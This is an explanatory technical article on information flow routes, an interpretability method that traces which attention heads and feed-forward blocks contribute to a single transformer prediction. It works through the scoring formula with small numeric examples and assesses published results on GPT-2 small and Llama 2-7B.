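# Tracing information flow routes in language models: how the method works and whether it carries over to larger and differently built models

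## Background: a prediction as a graph of additions

Information flow routes (IFR) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Ferrando and Voita (2024) proposed it in *Information Flow Routes*. The method works backwards from the model's output and keeps only the internal connections that contributed most at each step, which leaves a small graph linking some of the words in the prompt to the predicted next word. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse engineer what trained networks compute. IFR takes one run of the model per prediction, while the field's standard technique takes a new run for every component under test.

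### How a transformer adds up a prediction

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Different models split text differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. A stack of layers then updates these vectors.

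Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions in the text and consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. For each position, a head assigns attention weights, positive numbers that sum to one, to that position and all earlier ones. It then adds up transformed copies of the vectors at those positions, each multiplied by its weight. The head cannot use later positions, because the model has to predict the text there. The feed-forward block (FFN) transforms the vector at each position separately.

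Both blocks add their output to the vector they work on instead of overwriting it. The running vector at one position is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as the original token vector plus the outputs of all previous layers. They also showed that an attention block's output, which code usually computes in one large matrix multiplication, equals a sum of one vector per head.

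After the last layer, a final matrix (the unembedding) converts the vector at the last position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A standard function then turns the scores into probabilities. Since the unembedding is linear, the sum carries through to the scores, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the logits in this form:

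$$\text{logits} = \Big(x + \sum_{l,h} a^{l,h} + \sum_{l} m^{l}\Big)\, W_U$$

Here $x$ is the starting vector of the last token, $a^{l,h}$ is what head $h$ in layer $l$ added at that position, $m^l$ is what the FFN in layer $l$ added, and $W_U$ is the unembedding. GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads each, has 157 such terms: one starting vector, 144 head outputs and 12 FFN outputs.

Models rescale the vector before each block and before the unembedding (layer normalisation), so the equation holds only with the scaling factor fixed at its value from the run. The attention weights and FFN outputs also depend nonlinearly on everything earlier in the network. The sum therefore correctly describes what was added together in one run, but it does not show what the model would have done if one term had been different. Much of the disagreement about attribution methods stems from this limitation.

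The run can be drawn as a graph, with a node for each token's vector after each block of each layer and an edge for every operation that adds something to that vector. Attention edges run from earlier positions to later ones. FFN edges stay at their own position, as do the residual edges that carry the old vector forward. Every node is the sum of the edges that enter it. All the edges are present in every run. A 14-token sentence in GPT-2 small has 105 pairs of positions that attention can connect, and with 144 heads that makes 15,120 attention edges, before counting FFN edges. Route tracing assumes that only a small fraction of the edges matter for any one prediction.

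### A test sentence, and what counts as explaining it

Much of the evidence about such methods comes from one small task, indirect object identification (IOI), which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences of this type, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. The answer is a single token, and a person can write down a procedure for finding it: list the names, cross out the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Researchers still use the task. For example, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to study the sentences GPT-2 small gets wrong.

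Activation patching is the standard way to find out which parts of a model produce a given answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The experimenter first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, the vectors its components produce, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one component's activation replaced by its saved Louvre value. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", that component carried information about the landmark. The experimenter repeats this for every component of interest.

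The Louvre prompt is the counterfactual input, and it determines what the experiment can find. Patching from an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt would locate the parts of the model that respond to the language but miss those that respond to the landmark. In IOI, replacing the names with different ones while keeping the repetition shows where the model represents the names. Replacing them with three unrelated names also removes the repetition, which reveals the parts that depend on it. Patching cannot detect components that behave the same way on both prompts, however much the answer depends on them.

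Wang and colleagues used a refined version of patching to identify a circuit, a subgraph of the model that they proposed as the mechanism behind IOI. It has 26 attention heads. Some detect, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before. Others carry this signal to the last position, where they steer attention away from "John". A third group, the name mover heads, attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output.

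Faithfulness usually means how closely an explanation matches what drives the model's output. It differs from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since a yes-or-no standard may be impossible to meet. Wang and colleagues tested the faithfulness of their circuit by replacing the activation of every head outside it with that head's average on three-name sentences. The remaining heads kept 87% of the logit difference.

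That good score shows that the circuit reproduces the behaviour, but not that it contains everything the model can use to produce it. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had been idle took over the copying. So a part can matter in normal operation even if removing it changes little. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal would hurt the circuit and the full model to different degrees, and found gaps of up to 3.09 points, nearly as large as the original logit difference.

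Attribution instead divides the credit for a result among its contributors without a separate intervention on each. For example, in the equation for the logits, multiplying one head's vector by the column of $W_U$ for "Mary" gives the amount that head added directly to Mary's logit. One run gives this figure for all 157 terms. But the heads that detect the repeated name do so at the second "John", several tokens before the end, so what they write there is not among the 157 terms. Finding them means following the graph backwards from the heads that appear in the final sum.

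### From attention weights to routes

Attention weights are the obvious guide for tracing a prediction backwards, since they measure how much a head draws on each position. For years, researchers visualised them as if they were explanations. In 2019, Jain and Wallace reported that they could find very different attention weights that left a model's predictions almost unchanged, and concluded that attention is not explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this experiment let each weight vary freely, detached from the parameters that compute it. Neither side clearly won, but researchers have remained cautious about treating attention weights as explanations. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which examines why models mention a word after an instruction not to, found nearly the same attention to the instruction in failures and successes, and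 calls attention weights a routing signal, not a direct indicator of information use.

Raw attention weights have two fixable faults. The first builds up over layers. By the middle of a network, the vector at the position of "store" also contains information from "Mary" and "John", so heavy attention to that position no longer means heavy use of the word "store". *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) addresses this with two methods that trace the weights back to the input. Both first average each attention matrix equally with the identity matrix, to account for the residual stream, which carries the old vector forward. Attention rollout then treats each weight as the proportion of information passed on, multiplies the weights along each path between two nodes, and adds up the results. Attention flow treats the weights as capacities and computes the maximum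 flow through the graph. A path with weights 0.5 and 0.2 contributes 0.1 under rollout and can carry 0.2 under flow, because the smaller weight sets the limit.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer model trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out the input words one at a time, recorded how far the prediction moved, and compared the results with each method's scores. At the top layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. On DistilBERT, a larger pretrained model, they compared the scores with a gradient-based measure instead, and the gain nearly disappeared, with raw attention at 0.09 and the two new methods at 0.13 and 0.14. They also warned that in models such as GPT-2, where each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, both methods would favour the first tokens of the text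 unless corrected. Flow also needs more computation than rollout as texts get longer. Its computation grows with the fourth power of the text length, while rollout's grows with the square, so doubling the text multiplies the computation by 16 for flow and by four for rollout.

The other fault arises within a single layer. A head multiplies each attention weight by a transformed vector, so if that vector is close to zero, even a large weight contributes almost nothing. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measured the length of the weighted vector. Their measurements explained a puzzling result about BERT, a widely studied model that reads in both directions. Its heads put large weights on [SEP], a marker between text segments with no meaning of its own, yet changing those weights had no effect on the predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues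 found that the marker's transformed vectors are short, and tend to be shortest where the weights are largest (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the heads were in effect doing nothing despite the large weights.

Neither correction depends on which answer the model gave. In *Self-Attention Attribution*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020) scored attention weights by their effect on the answer. They scaled a layer's attention weights up from zero to their actual values in 20 steps and summed how sensitive the prediction was to each weight at each step. They then used these scores to build attribution trees from the top of BERT down, keeping only connections that scored above 40% of the strongest one in their layer. These trees are close in shape to an IFR graph. Word patterns taken from high-scoring connections also worked as attacks, which gives the trees some practical support. Adding one such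 pattern to the input cut a fine-tuned BERT's accuracy on one class of a reasoning task from 82.87% to 0.8%.

IFR takes its measure of importance from ALTI, which Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) developed in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* to correct two earlier measures, rollout and vector length. Rollout assumes that attention and the residual stream always contribute half each, whereas ALTI measures the residual share along with the rest. Vector length ignores direction. Suppose a node is the sum of three vectors, (3, 0), (0, 5) and (0, −5). The last two are the longest, but they cancel, leaving (3, 0). ALTI assigns importance according to how close each vector is to the sum, so here the first gets all of it. This seems right as a description of where the result came from, but it is a poor guide to what an intervention would do, since deleting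 either of the long vectors would change the sum more than deleting the first.

In tests on three BERT-type models, ALTI was better than every method it was compared with at identifying the words that mattered. On short film reviews, deleting the words ALTI ranked highest lowered BERT's confidence by 0.317 on average, compared with 0.223 for the best-scoring gradient method and 0.074 for rollout. These tests check only the final ranking of input words, not the path by which credit reached them. ALTI also leaves out the FFN's output, and because it ignores the classifier on top of the model, it cannot show why the model preferred one answer to another.

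Ferrando and Voita kept ALTI's measure for single steps, dropped the rollout that had combined the steps, and added edges for the FFNs. They also moved from BERT-type classifiers to models that generate text. They checked their routes against the known IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, then applied the method to Llama 2-7B, where no such circuit was available for comparison. GPT-2 small is convenient for checking an explanation, but few people have a practical reason to want its predictions explained. Wang and colleagues noted that it is orders of magnitude smaller than leading models. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, they found that some of the heads writing directly to the answer did not attend to the two names as expected. Elhage and colleagues hoped that reverse engineering would help explain safety problems in current models and anticipate those of more powerful ones.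 IFR can serve that purpose only if it also works on the models people use, which are far larger than the 12-layer GPT-2 small, often differ from it in design, and may produce thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer.

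## How a route is computed

IFR requires one run of the model, known as a forward pass, during which a program saves the vectors that the blocks produce. The program then computes the route by doing arithmetic on those vectors.

### Splitting the run into nodes and terms

Each token has two nodes per layer, one after each block. A 14-token sentence such as the IOI example therefore has 350 nodes in GPT-2 small, including the 14 starting vectors.

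The node after an FFN is the sum of two vectors, the node just below it and the FFN's output. The node after an attention block is the sum of many more, because IFR splits the block's output by head and by source token. At position $i$ the sum is:

$$x_i^{A} = x_i + \sum_{h}\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{i,j}^{h}\,x_j L\,W_V^{h}W_O^{h}$$

Here $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$ before the block, and $\alpha_{i,j}^{h}$ is the attention weight that head $h$ gives to position $j$. The head multiplies the vector from position $j$ by $W_V^h$, which compresses it (from 768 numbers to 64 in GPT-2 small), and then by $W_O^h$, which expands it back to full size. In a 14-token prompt, the last token receives 168 of these terms in each layer of GPT-2 small (12 heads times 14 source tokens), and the old residual vector brings the total to 169.

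The matrix $L$ stands in for layer normalisation. Normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned constant. Only the division prevents this from being a fixed linear map plus a constant. Ferrando and Voita therefore hold the standard deviation at its value from the run, so that they can combine the subtraction, the division and the gain into one matrix.

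Holding the standard deviation and the attention weights fixed does not change any number from the run, but it does determine which positions get credit. Each term is still the vector that the head added for that source token, apart from the constants. IFR credits the term entirely to its source position $j$, even though the head computes its attention weights by comparing the vector at position $i$ with the vectors at all positions up to $i$. So a route can show that a head copied something from "Mary" to the end of the sentence, but not what made the head attend to "Mary".

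The formula also has no term for the learned constants in GPT-2's normalisation and attention matrices. Since a head's attention weights sum to one, these constants add up to the same vector at every position and for every prompt, so leaving them out of a route loses little. Ferrando and colleagues included some of the constants in ALTI's version of the sum, but they gave them no share of the credit either.

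In *LM Transparency Tool*, Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) released an interactive implementation. It saves the residual stream before and after each block, each block's output, the attention weights, the per-token terms inside each head, and the FFN neurons' activations. Because a language model predicts a next token at every position in the prompt, users can switch between the routes for these predictions after a single pass. Tufanov and colleagues tested the tool on models of up to 30 billion parameters. They built it for a single machine and warned that it might not work on larger models, which need several.

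### Scoring the terms of one sum

Suppose a node's vector $y$ is the sum of terms $z_1, \dots, z_m$. IFR gives each term a proximity and then divides by the total so that the importances at a node add up to one:

$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y\rVert_1,\ 0\big)$$

$$\text{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\text{proximity}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \text{proximity}(z_k, y)}$$

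$\lVert y\rVert_1$ is the L1 length of $y$, the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates. Removing $z_j$ from the sum leaves $y - z_j$, so the proximity of $z_j$ is the amount by which the sum's L1 length would decrease without it. If removing a term would make the sum longer, its proximity is zero.

For a small example, let $y$ be the residual stream at the last position after an attention block, and suppose it has two coordinates and is the sum of three terms. The old residual vector is $z_1 = (4, 1)$, one head's term from "Mary" is $z_2 = (1, 2)$, and the same head's term from "store" is $z_3 = (-1, 0)$. Then $y = (4, 3)$, which has length 7.

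- Without $z_1$, the sum would be $(0, 2)$, with length 2. The proximity is 5.
- Without $z_2$, it would be $(3, 1)$, with length 4. The proximity is 3.
- Without $z_3$, it would be $(5, 3)$, with length 8. That is longer than 7, so the proximity is zero.

The proximities total 8, so the importances are 0.625, 0.375 and 0. With a threshold of 0.03, the route includes the residual edge and the edge from "Mary" but not the one from "store".

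The formula is taken unchanged from ALTI. Ferrando and colleagues preferred it to vector length partly because length ignores direction, which they found varies a lot among the terms. In BERT-type models, the residual streams of different tokens point in nearly the same direction, but the terms inside the sum spread out almost at random, especially in the early layers. They also preferred it because in many trained models a few coordinates take extremely large values, and these dominate Euclidean length because it squares every coordinate, which L1 length does not.

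That reduces the influence of large coordinates but doesn't remove it. If $z_1$ has a third coordinate of 100 and the other two terms have a third coordinate of 0, the sum becomes $(4, 3, 100)$, with length 107.

| Term | Proximity, two coordinates | Importance | Proximity, three coordinates | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ (old residual vector) | 5 | 0.625 | 105 | 0.972 |
| $z_2$ ("Mary") | 3 | 0.375 | 3 | 0.028 |
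| $z_3$ ("store") | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The proximity of the "Mary" term is still 3 because its vector has not changed, but the total has risen from 8 to 108. The term's share therefore drops to 0.028, and a threshold of 0.03 now removes it from the route. With Euclidean length in the same formula, its share would have been below 0.001, so L1 does help a good deal.

The value 0.028 correctly shows that the "Mary" term makes up very little of the new vector, but it may understate how much the next block uses that term. The block takes a normalised copy of the vector as input, and the learned gain may have shrunk the huge coordinate in that copy to almost nothing. The "Mary" term could then be a large part of what the block uses. ALTI was less affected by this problem because the BERT-type models it was built for normalise after the addition, so Ferrando and colleagues scored terms that already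 included the gain. GPT-2 and Llama 2 normalise at the entrance to each block, and IFR scores the sum before that happens.

The rule also favours terms that point the same way as the rest of the sum. A term one tenth as long as everything else combined lengthens the sum by 10% if it points in the same direction, and gets an importance of about 0.09. If its direction is unrelated to the rest, it lengthens the sum by only about 0.5% and gets about 0.005, assuming the vector has many coordinates and none dominates. A threshold of 0.03 would keep the term in the first case and drop it in the second, although its length is the same. This seems like a weakness for tracing information, because a head that adds new information may well write it in a direction the residual stream was not using.

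### Following the edges down

An attention node has one term per head and source token, but a route has only one edge between two nodes. IFR therefore scores each head's term separately, as a sub-edge, and adds up the sub-edges that connect the same two nodes. For position $i$ and source $j$, the importance of the edge is

$$e_{i,j} = \sum_h e_{i,j}^{h} \quad (j \ne i), \qquad e_{i,i} = \sum_h e_{i,i}^{h} + e_i^{r}$$

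where $e_{i,j}^{h}$ is the importance of head $h$'s term and $e_i^{r}$ is that of the old residual vector. The edge from a position to itself thus mixes two things, the vector that passed through untouched and whatever the heads read from that same position. Only the sub-edges tell them apart. In the 14-token sentence, adding up the heads reduces the 15,120 per-head connections to 1,260 edges.

The FFN is simpler. Its whole output is one term, the old vector is the other, and IFR scores both against their sum.

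The search then goes as follows:

1. Start from one node, the last token's residual stream after the final layer.
2. Score every edge that enters it, and keep those with an importance above the threshold τ.
3. Move to the nodes at the lower ends of the kept edges and repeat, until the search reaches the starting vectors of the tokens.

IFR builds the graph from the top, starting at the prediction, because a head can move a lot of information between two early tokens and still be irrelevant to the prediction if nothing on the way there uses the result. The route therefore omits any edge into a node the search never reaches, however important the edge is to that node.

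The search branches only at attention blocks. The two edges into an FFN node come from the same node below, and their importances sum to one, so at least one is 0.5 or more. With any threshold below 0.5, the search always continues downwards at the same position, and the FFN's score only determines whether the FFN appears in the drawing.

The threshold limits how many edges the route can keep at each node. Since the importances at a node sum to one, no more than 24 edges can each exceed 0.04, and no more than 99 can each exceed 0.01. Ferrando and Voita used 0.04 to draw routes for GPT-2 small, 0.03 to count how often each of its heads appeared, and 0.01 for Llama 2-7B. They gave no rule for choosing the value, and users of the LM Transparency Tool can adjust it. Lowering the threshold can only add edges, so a prediction's route at one threshold includes its route at any higher threshold.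 But if a node draws equally on 200 earlier tokens, each can have an importance of at most 0.005, so a threshold of 0.01 drops them all, though together they may supply most of the vector.

Ferrando and Voita also describe a stricter version of the search, which sets every sub-edge below τ to zero and rescales the rest before testing the edges. Rescaling can only raise the remaining values, so in effect an edge survives if at least one of its sub-edges reaches the threshold on its own. Suppose 12 heads each carried an equal twelfth of the "Mary" term $(1, 2)$. Each sub-edge would have an importance of about 0.031, and the whole edge would have 0.375. At a threshold of 0.04, the plain search would keep the edge and the stricter one would remove it. Ferrando and Voita noticed no significant differences between the two versions in their experiments, which suggests that such evenly shared edges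 had little effect on their results. They use the stricter version for their main results.

They also mention using separate thresholds for attention and FFN edges, but did not do so. They offer this option because FFN edges generally score higher than individual heads. They expected this difference, since they divide the attention block into heads and leave the FFN whole.

Ferrando and Voita posted the paper in February 2024, revised it in April and published it later that year at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. The April revision and the published paper use the same score and formulas. The main difference for anyone implementing the method is that the stricter search and the separate thresholds are in the main text of the revision but in an appendix of the published paper.

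IFR compares each edge's importance with the threshold separately and never multiplies importances along a path. ALTI did multiply them, as rollout does with attention weights. Suppose an edge into the final node has an importance of 0.05, and so does an edge into the node below it. ALTI would attribute 0.0025 of the final vector to the second edge's source along this path, while IFR would keep both edges at a threshold of 0.04. A word at the bottom of an IFR route therefore has a chain of locally important edges leading up from it, but the route does not show how much of the final vector came from that word. Ranking the input words requires combining the importances.

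The LM Transparency Tool can break an edge down further. Clicking on an attention edge shows which head is mostly responsible for it, along with a map of that head's attention weights and a map of its contributions. The contributions sum to the head's importance at that step, so a head that attends strongly somewhere but adds almost nothing has a nearly blank contribution map. Clicking on an FFN lists the neurons that contributed most. The FFN's output can be split this way because it is also a sum, with one vector per neuron. Tufanov and colleagues contrast their list with earlier tools that ranked neurons by how strongly they activated.

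### Effects of the scoring rule

The "store" term in the example gets an importance of 0, as if it were absent, even though it lowered the first coordinate from 5 to 4. IFR assigns 0 to every term whose removal would lengthen the sum. Some of these terms may be useful. For instance, a head might erase something that an earlier layer wrote to the residual stream, and its term would then point against the vector it is correcting. A route does not show such a head, even if the correction determined the answer.

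Other methods keep the sign. *Contribution Weights* (ICML 2026) uses a projection to score a token's influence within a layer, so the score reflects the attention weight, the size of the transformed vector and how well that vector lines up with the layer's output. The simplest projection of the three example terms onto their sum gives shares of 0.76, 0.40 and −0.16, which also add up to one, with the "store" term negative. The paper applies its measure to attention sinks, tokens that attract a lot of attention without carrying much meaning, and concludes that they actively suppress information as well as absorbing spare attention. If that is right, a score that sets negative values to zero could miss some of what they do.

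Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, also trace a prediction backwards from a single forward pass, but they use signed credit. They start with how much each component added to the predicted token's score. At each step back, they split the credit according to how far each part pushed in the relevant direction, and parts that pushed the other way receive negative credit. They point out that IFR's token scores can never be negative. However, signed shares can become very large. If two terms of 100 and −99 add up to 1, their shares are 100 and −99, and after a few such steps these values would overwhelm all the others. Chen and colleagues have to set a minimum size for the denominator to prevent this. IFR avoids the problem by cutting negative values to zero, and its importances always stay between 0 and 1.

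More rarely, the cut can leave the importance undefined. Suppose the old residual vector is $(10, 0)$ and the FFN adds $(-8, 3)$. The sum is $(2, 3)$, with length 5, while the two terms have lengths 10 and 11. Removing either term would leave something longer than the sum, so both proximities are zero and the importance is zero divided by zero. An implementation needs its own rule for this case. It can only arise when the terms of a sum largely cancel, which should be uncommon, but an FFN that erases most of a position's residual stream would produce it.

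The search starts from the last token's final vector and never uses the unembedding, so the route doesn't depend on the predicted token. In the IOI sentence, the route for "Mary" is also the route for "John" and every other word in the vocabulary, because it describes how the model built the vector it used to score them all. Ferrando and Voita get some of the missing contrast by extracting routes for a second prompt, such as one with three different names, and checking which heads appear in only one set of routes. IFR needs a counterfactual input only for this comparison.

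The same limitation applies at every step below the top. When the search moves down to a node, it scores that node's terms against the whole vector, even if the edge above used only part of it. Suppose a head in the next layer reads only the second coordinate of $(4, 3)$. The old residual vector supplied 1 of the 3 it reads and "Mary" supplied 2, so "Mary" accounts for two thirds of what the head uses. IFR still gives "Mary" a score of 0.375. Over several layers, a route can therefore drift towards whatever dominates the vectors it passes through, and away from the information that the prediction depended on.

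Scores also depend on how finely the method divides a block. Suppose the "Mary" term $(1, 2)$ came from two heads instead of one. If the heads added $(4, -2)$ and $(-3, 4)$, their proximities would be 2 and 0, and the edge from "Mary" would have an importance of 0.286. If they added $(3, 3)$ and $(-2, -1)$, the proximities would be 6 and 0, and the importance would be 0.545. ALTI adds the heads together before scoring, which gives $(1, 2)$ and an importance of 0.375 in both cases. IFR scores the heads one at a time to show which ones matter. As a result, heads that partly cancel can make an edge look weaker or stronger than it is.

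The importances also depend on the coordinate system, since L1 length changes when the axes rotate. Turning all the example vectors by 45 degrees preserves their Euclidean lengths and the angles between them, but changes the importances from 0.625 and 0.375 to 0.667 and 0.333. The shift is small, and L1 is probably still the better choice given how a single large coordinate affects Euclidean length. Still, the shift supports Chen and colleagues' description of IFR's proximity rule as chosen rather than dictated by the transformer's structure. Their own method also involves choices, such as giving equal weight to the three ways earlier components can influence a head, although they report that their results are stable when they vary these choices.

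The number of heads is likely to matter most when comparing models. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer and Llama 2-7B has 32, so the last of 14 tokens receives 169 terms in each attention block of GPT-2 small and 449 in each block of Llama 2-7B. The same threshold is therefore harder for a single head to meet in Llama 2-7B, while each FFN still enters the sum as one term.

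## What the routes showed in GPT-2 and Llama 2, and what changes with size

### Known circuits in GPT-2 small

Ferrando and Voita began with two tasks for which other researchers had already used patching to find circuits in GPT-2 small. For IOI, they extracted routes at a threshold of 0.03 and computed each head's activation frequency, the share of examples in which the route included at least one of the head's sub-edges. The routes consisted largely of heads from Wang and colleagues' circuit, but several heads outside the circuit appeared in nearly every route.

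The researchers also extracted routes for prompts with three different names, to see what was specific to the task. The extra heads appeared just as often in those routes, so they disappeared from the difference between the two sets. These heads seem to be generic ones that GPT-2 small uses for sentences of this form whether or not a name repeats.

This result shows that the routes pass through the known heads. It shows less about how well someone could identify the circuit from the routes alone, because Ferrando and Voita plotted the overlap but did not count how many of the circuit's 26 heads they recovered or how many heads outside the circuit they also included.

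Previous-token heads, which copy information from each token to the next, are part of Wang and colleagues' circuit, yet they were equally frequent in both sets of routes. Ferrando and Voita count this as an advantage over patching, since the comparison shows that these heads are not specific to IOI. But activation frequency only measures how often a head wrote enough to pass the threshold. In "When Mary and John went to the store", a previous-token head writes at "went" that the preceding word was "John", and later heads use this to detect that "John" has occurred before. With three different names, the head writes just as much at "went", but "John" is not repeated, so later heads have no match to detect. Patching detects the previous-token head because it compares what the head wrote, so the two results are compatible.

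The other task, greater-than, uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien found a circuit for it by patching in activations from prompts whose first year ends in 01. The heads in this circuit were among those that appeared most often in the IFR routes, again along with many others. But when Ferrando and Voita used the 01 prompts as their contrast, every head that was important for the original prompts stayed important. When the first year ended in 00 instead, the contributions changed and the greater-than heads became less important.

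They explain the difference by noting that a number above 01 still requires a comparison, since 00 would be wrong, and they conclude that patching is fragile because its results depend on the template. Patching results do depend on the template, but their explanation for the difference between 01 and 00 seems weak. There are 98 two-digit endings above 01 and 99 above 00, so it is hard to see why the model would need its greater-than heads much more for 01 than for 00. Round years may also split into tokens differently, which would change the routes for reasons unrelated to the comparison. The 01 result need not contradict the patching experiment either, because the greater-than heads can write as much as before while favouring almost every ending instead of only those above 32, and activation frequencies would not show that change.

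Ferrando and Voita found similar routes for both tasks in OPT-125m, a Meta model with as many layers and heads as GPT-2 small, so the results don't seem to depend on the details of GPT-2's training. Because the two models are the same size, this finding isn't evidence about larger ones.

IFR took 5 seconds for a batch of 50 IOI examples. ACDC, an automated search that finds circuits by patching, takes 8 minutes for such a batch on a single GPU, 96 times as long, which Ferrando and Voita round to 100. They took the ACDC figure from its developers, so different hardware may account for part of the gap. The outputs also differ, because ACDC returns one circuit for the whole task and tests each connection by intervention, while IFR returns a separate route for each example without testing connections this way. The ratio should grow with model size because patching takes a separate run for each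 component, and Llama 2-7B has 1,056 heads and FFNs, compared with 156 in GPT-2 small. The comparison leaves out faster approximations to patching that already existed at the time.

### Patterns in Llama 2-7B

Ferrando and Voita looked for regularities in how Llama 2-7B processes ordinary text, using 1,000 sentences from C4, a large collection of web pages. For each prediction, they used IFR's score to measure how much every head and FFN contributed to the residual stream at the position making the prediction, which gave 1,056 numbers. This skips most of IFR's tracing, because it leaves out what heads did at earlier positions.

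They then used t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together on a two-dimensional map. Function words such as prepositions and determiners formed clusters by part of speech, and these were clear enough that the part of speech could be inferred from the scores. Content words mostly ended up in one large cluster, with verbs somewhat apart from nouns. The map also separated the first token of a word from its later tokens, which split numbers into two groups. The part of speech of the current token mattered more than that of the next one, though this comparison is a little noisy because they took the next token from the text instead of from the model's prediction.

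Heads and FFNs passed the threshold or scored highly more often in the lower layers than in the upper ones, except for the last FFN, which was very important. Ferrando and Voita suggest that lower layers extract general information and upper layers do more specialised work. Some of this decline could also come from how the score is calculated, because the residual stream vector tends to get longer as blocks add to it, so an addition of constant length makes up a smaller share of the sum in later layers.

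Previous-token heads and subword-merging heads stood out. Ferrando and Voita call a head a previous-token head if it draws more than half of its influence from the previous token in at least 70% of cases. Llama 2-7B has several, and almost all of them are by far the most important heads in their layers. Subword-merging heads combine the pieces of a split word. At later pieces, such a head draws more than half of its influence from earlier pieces of the same word in at least 70% of cases, and at the first piece it contributes almost nothing. These heads occur in the lower layers and are also among the most important there. Researchers had already found both kinds in translation models, usually by looking at attention weights, while Ferrando and Voita define them by contributions.

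Of the 826 points in one outlying cluster on the map, 823 were the first period in a text. In all but the first and last few layers, every head and FFN scored close to zero at these positions, so the routes there ran straight up the residual stream even at a threshold of 0.01. Later tokens attended to the period much as they did to the start-of-text token, a marker before the first word. In one head in layer 18, for example, attention was spread between the two. This also happened with the period in "St. Thomas", which does not end a sentence. Ferrando and Voita suggest checking whether this causes errors in the model's text.

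They also compared the heads' average scores on different kinds of text: C4, translated sentences in English, Russian, Italian and Spanish, program code, and addition and subtraction problems. Some heads that scored among the lowest on C4 were the most important for addition. Different heads stood out for code, addition and non-English text. Addition and subtraction shared most of their important heads, but each had a few that were active only for that operation. They found heads for non-English text in general but none for a particular language, perhaps because the training data contained too little text in each non-English language.

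For a few of these heads, Ferrando and Voita checked the result against the model's weights. They found the main directions of the matrix that determines a head's output and looked up which tokens each direction promotes. One direction of a code head in layer 19 promoted "return" and its variants, and a code head in layer 17 had directions for Java and for Apple's software. A non-English head in layer 23 promoted Italian and French words. This check supports the result without relying on the importance score, but it covers only a handful of heads. A head that can promote "return" also may not have influenced the prediction in a given program.

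None of these findings about Llama 2-7B comes from an intervention. Ferrando and Voita consider this a strength of the method, because interventions can trigger self-repair, as when idle heads took over the copying in IOI. IFR avoids that problem by not intervening, but this also means a high score doesn't show that the head was necessary. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reuses the same proximity score and describes it as a measure of how much information a source contributes, not of its direct causal effect.

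Earlier patching studies provide causal support for the IOI and greater-than heads, but not for the generic heads in GPT-2 small. In Llama 2-7B, the findings about the clusters, the previous-token and subword-merging heads, and the domain heads are all descriptive. One could easily test the domain head in layer 19 by disabling it and checking whether predictions worsened more on code than on web text. The first-period finding has stronger support, because Sun, Chen and colleagues found a closely related result by intervening on the same model.

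### One threshold for different models

A rough calculation suggests that lowering the threshold to 0.01 for Llama 2-7B was reasonable for short sentences. In GPT-2 small, the last of 14 tokens receives 169 terms. If these were equally important, each would have an importance of about 0.0059, and a threshold of 0.03 would be about five times that. In Llama 2-7B, a token in the same position receives 449 terms, so the equal share is about 0.0022. A threshold of 0.01 is about 4.5 times this share, while 0.03 would be more than 13 times.

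The equal share also depends on the token's position, because later tokens receive more terms. The table gives the threshold as a multiple of the equal share and includes Llama 2-70B, which has 64 heads per layer, for comparison.

| Position in the text | GPT-2 small, τ = 0.03 | Llama 2-7B, τ = 0.03 | Llama 2-7B, τ = 0.01 | Llama 2-70B, τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd token | 0.75 | 2.0 | 0.65 | 1.3 |
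| 14th token | 5.1 | 13.5 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| 200th token | 72 | 192 | 64 | 128 |

No single value of τ is equally strict across models or token positions. Matching its strictness at the 14th token of Llama 2-7B would take a threshold of about 0.005 in Llama 2-70B. Within one model, a value that suits the 14th token keeps nearly every edge at the second token if importance is spread evenly, while at the 200th it keeps only edges where importance is strongly concentrated.

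Real importances are far from equal. The old residual vector often accounts for a large share, and many heads attend mostly to one or two tokens. A head that takes everything from one token produces one large term however long the text is. On long texts, a fixed threshold therefore favours heads that copy from one token over heads that gather a little from many, even if both add vectors of the same length.

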